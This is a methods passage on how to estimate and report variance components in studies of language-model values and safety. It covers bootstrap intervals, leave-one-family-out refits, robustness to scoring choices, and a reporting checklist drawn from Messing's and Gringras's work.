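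Researchers who prefer restricted maximum likelihood can compute intervals with a parametric bootstrap. They simulate many new datasets from the estimated components, refit the model to each one and take the interval from the resulting estimates. Messing found that simpler 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time when a factor such as wording had three levels, and that the bootstrap corrected this.

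### Refitting and reporting

The researcher should refit the statistical model without each family of language models in turn, and do the same for each method. Removing one language model at a time is a weaker check because its close relatives stay in the data. In Messing's safety data, the terms involving judges made up 73% of the error variance with all three judges and between 68% and 83% when any one was dropped, so no single judge produced the result.

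A study should check whether its findings hold without a model that helped build the test. Gringras built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six language models tested, and therefore repeated the main analysis without it. The most important finding, that one scaffold lowered safety scores, remained. Changing the scoring rule can affect findings more than excluding any one model. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a language model judge would have changed four of Gringras's five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

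Researchers have so many choices that they can find an analysis that suits them without intending to. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance and reported results for 18 combinations of the most important ones, plus a further 384 in an exploratory analysis. A study of values could do the same on a smaller scale, for example by varying how refusals are treated, how scores are centred and whether methods are fixed or random.

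The report should give every component with its interval and degrees of freedom, including those estimated as zero. If a component is missing from the table, readers can't tell whether the estimate was zero or the design couldn't measure it. A small sample can also produce a zero estimate by chance. With five language models, the 15,000-call plan would give a zero estimate about one time in seven for the component whose true value is 0.158.

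Messing's checklist gives the minimum that any study of this kind should report: the exact prompts, the name, version and provider of each language model, the dates, the temperature, the number of repetitions and the scoring rule. Better reports also explain how the authors produced the wordings and why they chose the numbers of items, wordings and repetitions. A study of values should also report the families of the language models and the numbers of refusals, unreadable answers and excluded models by value and method.

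She should also publish the individual answers if she can. Other researchers could then calculate the coefficient for a different object of measurement, or with methods treated as fixed instead of random, without repeating the 15,000 calls.
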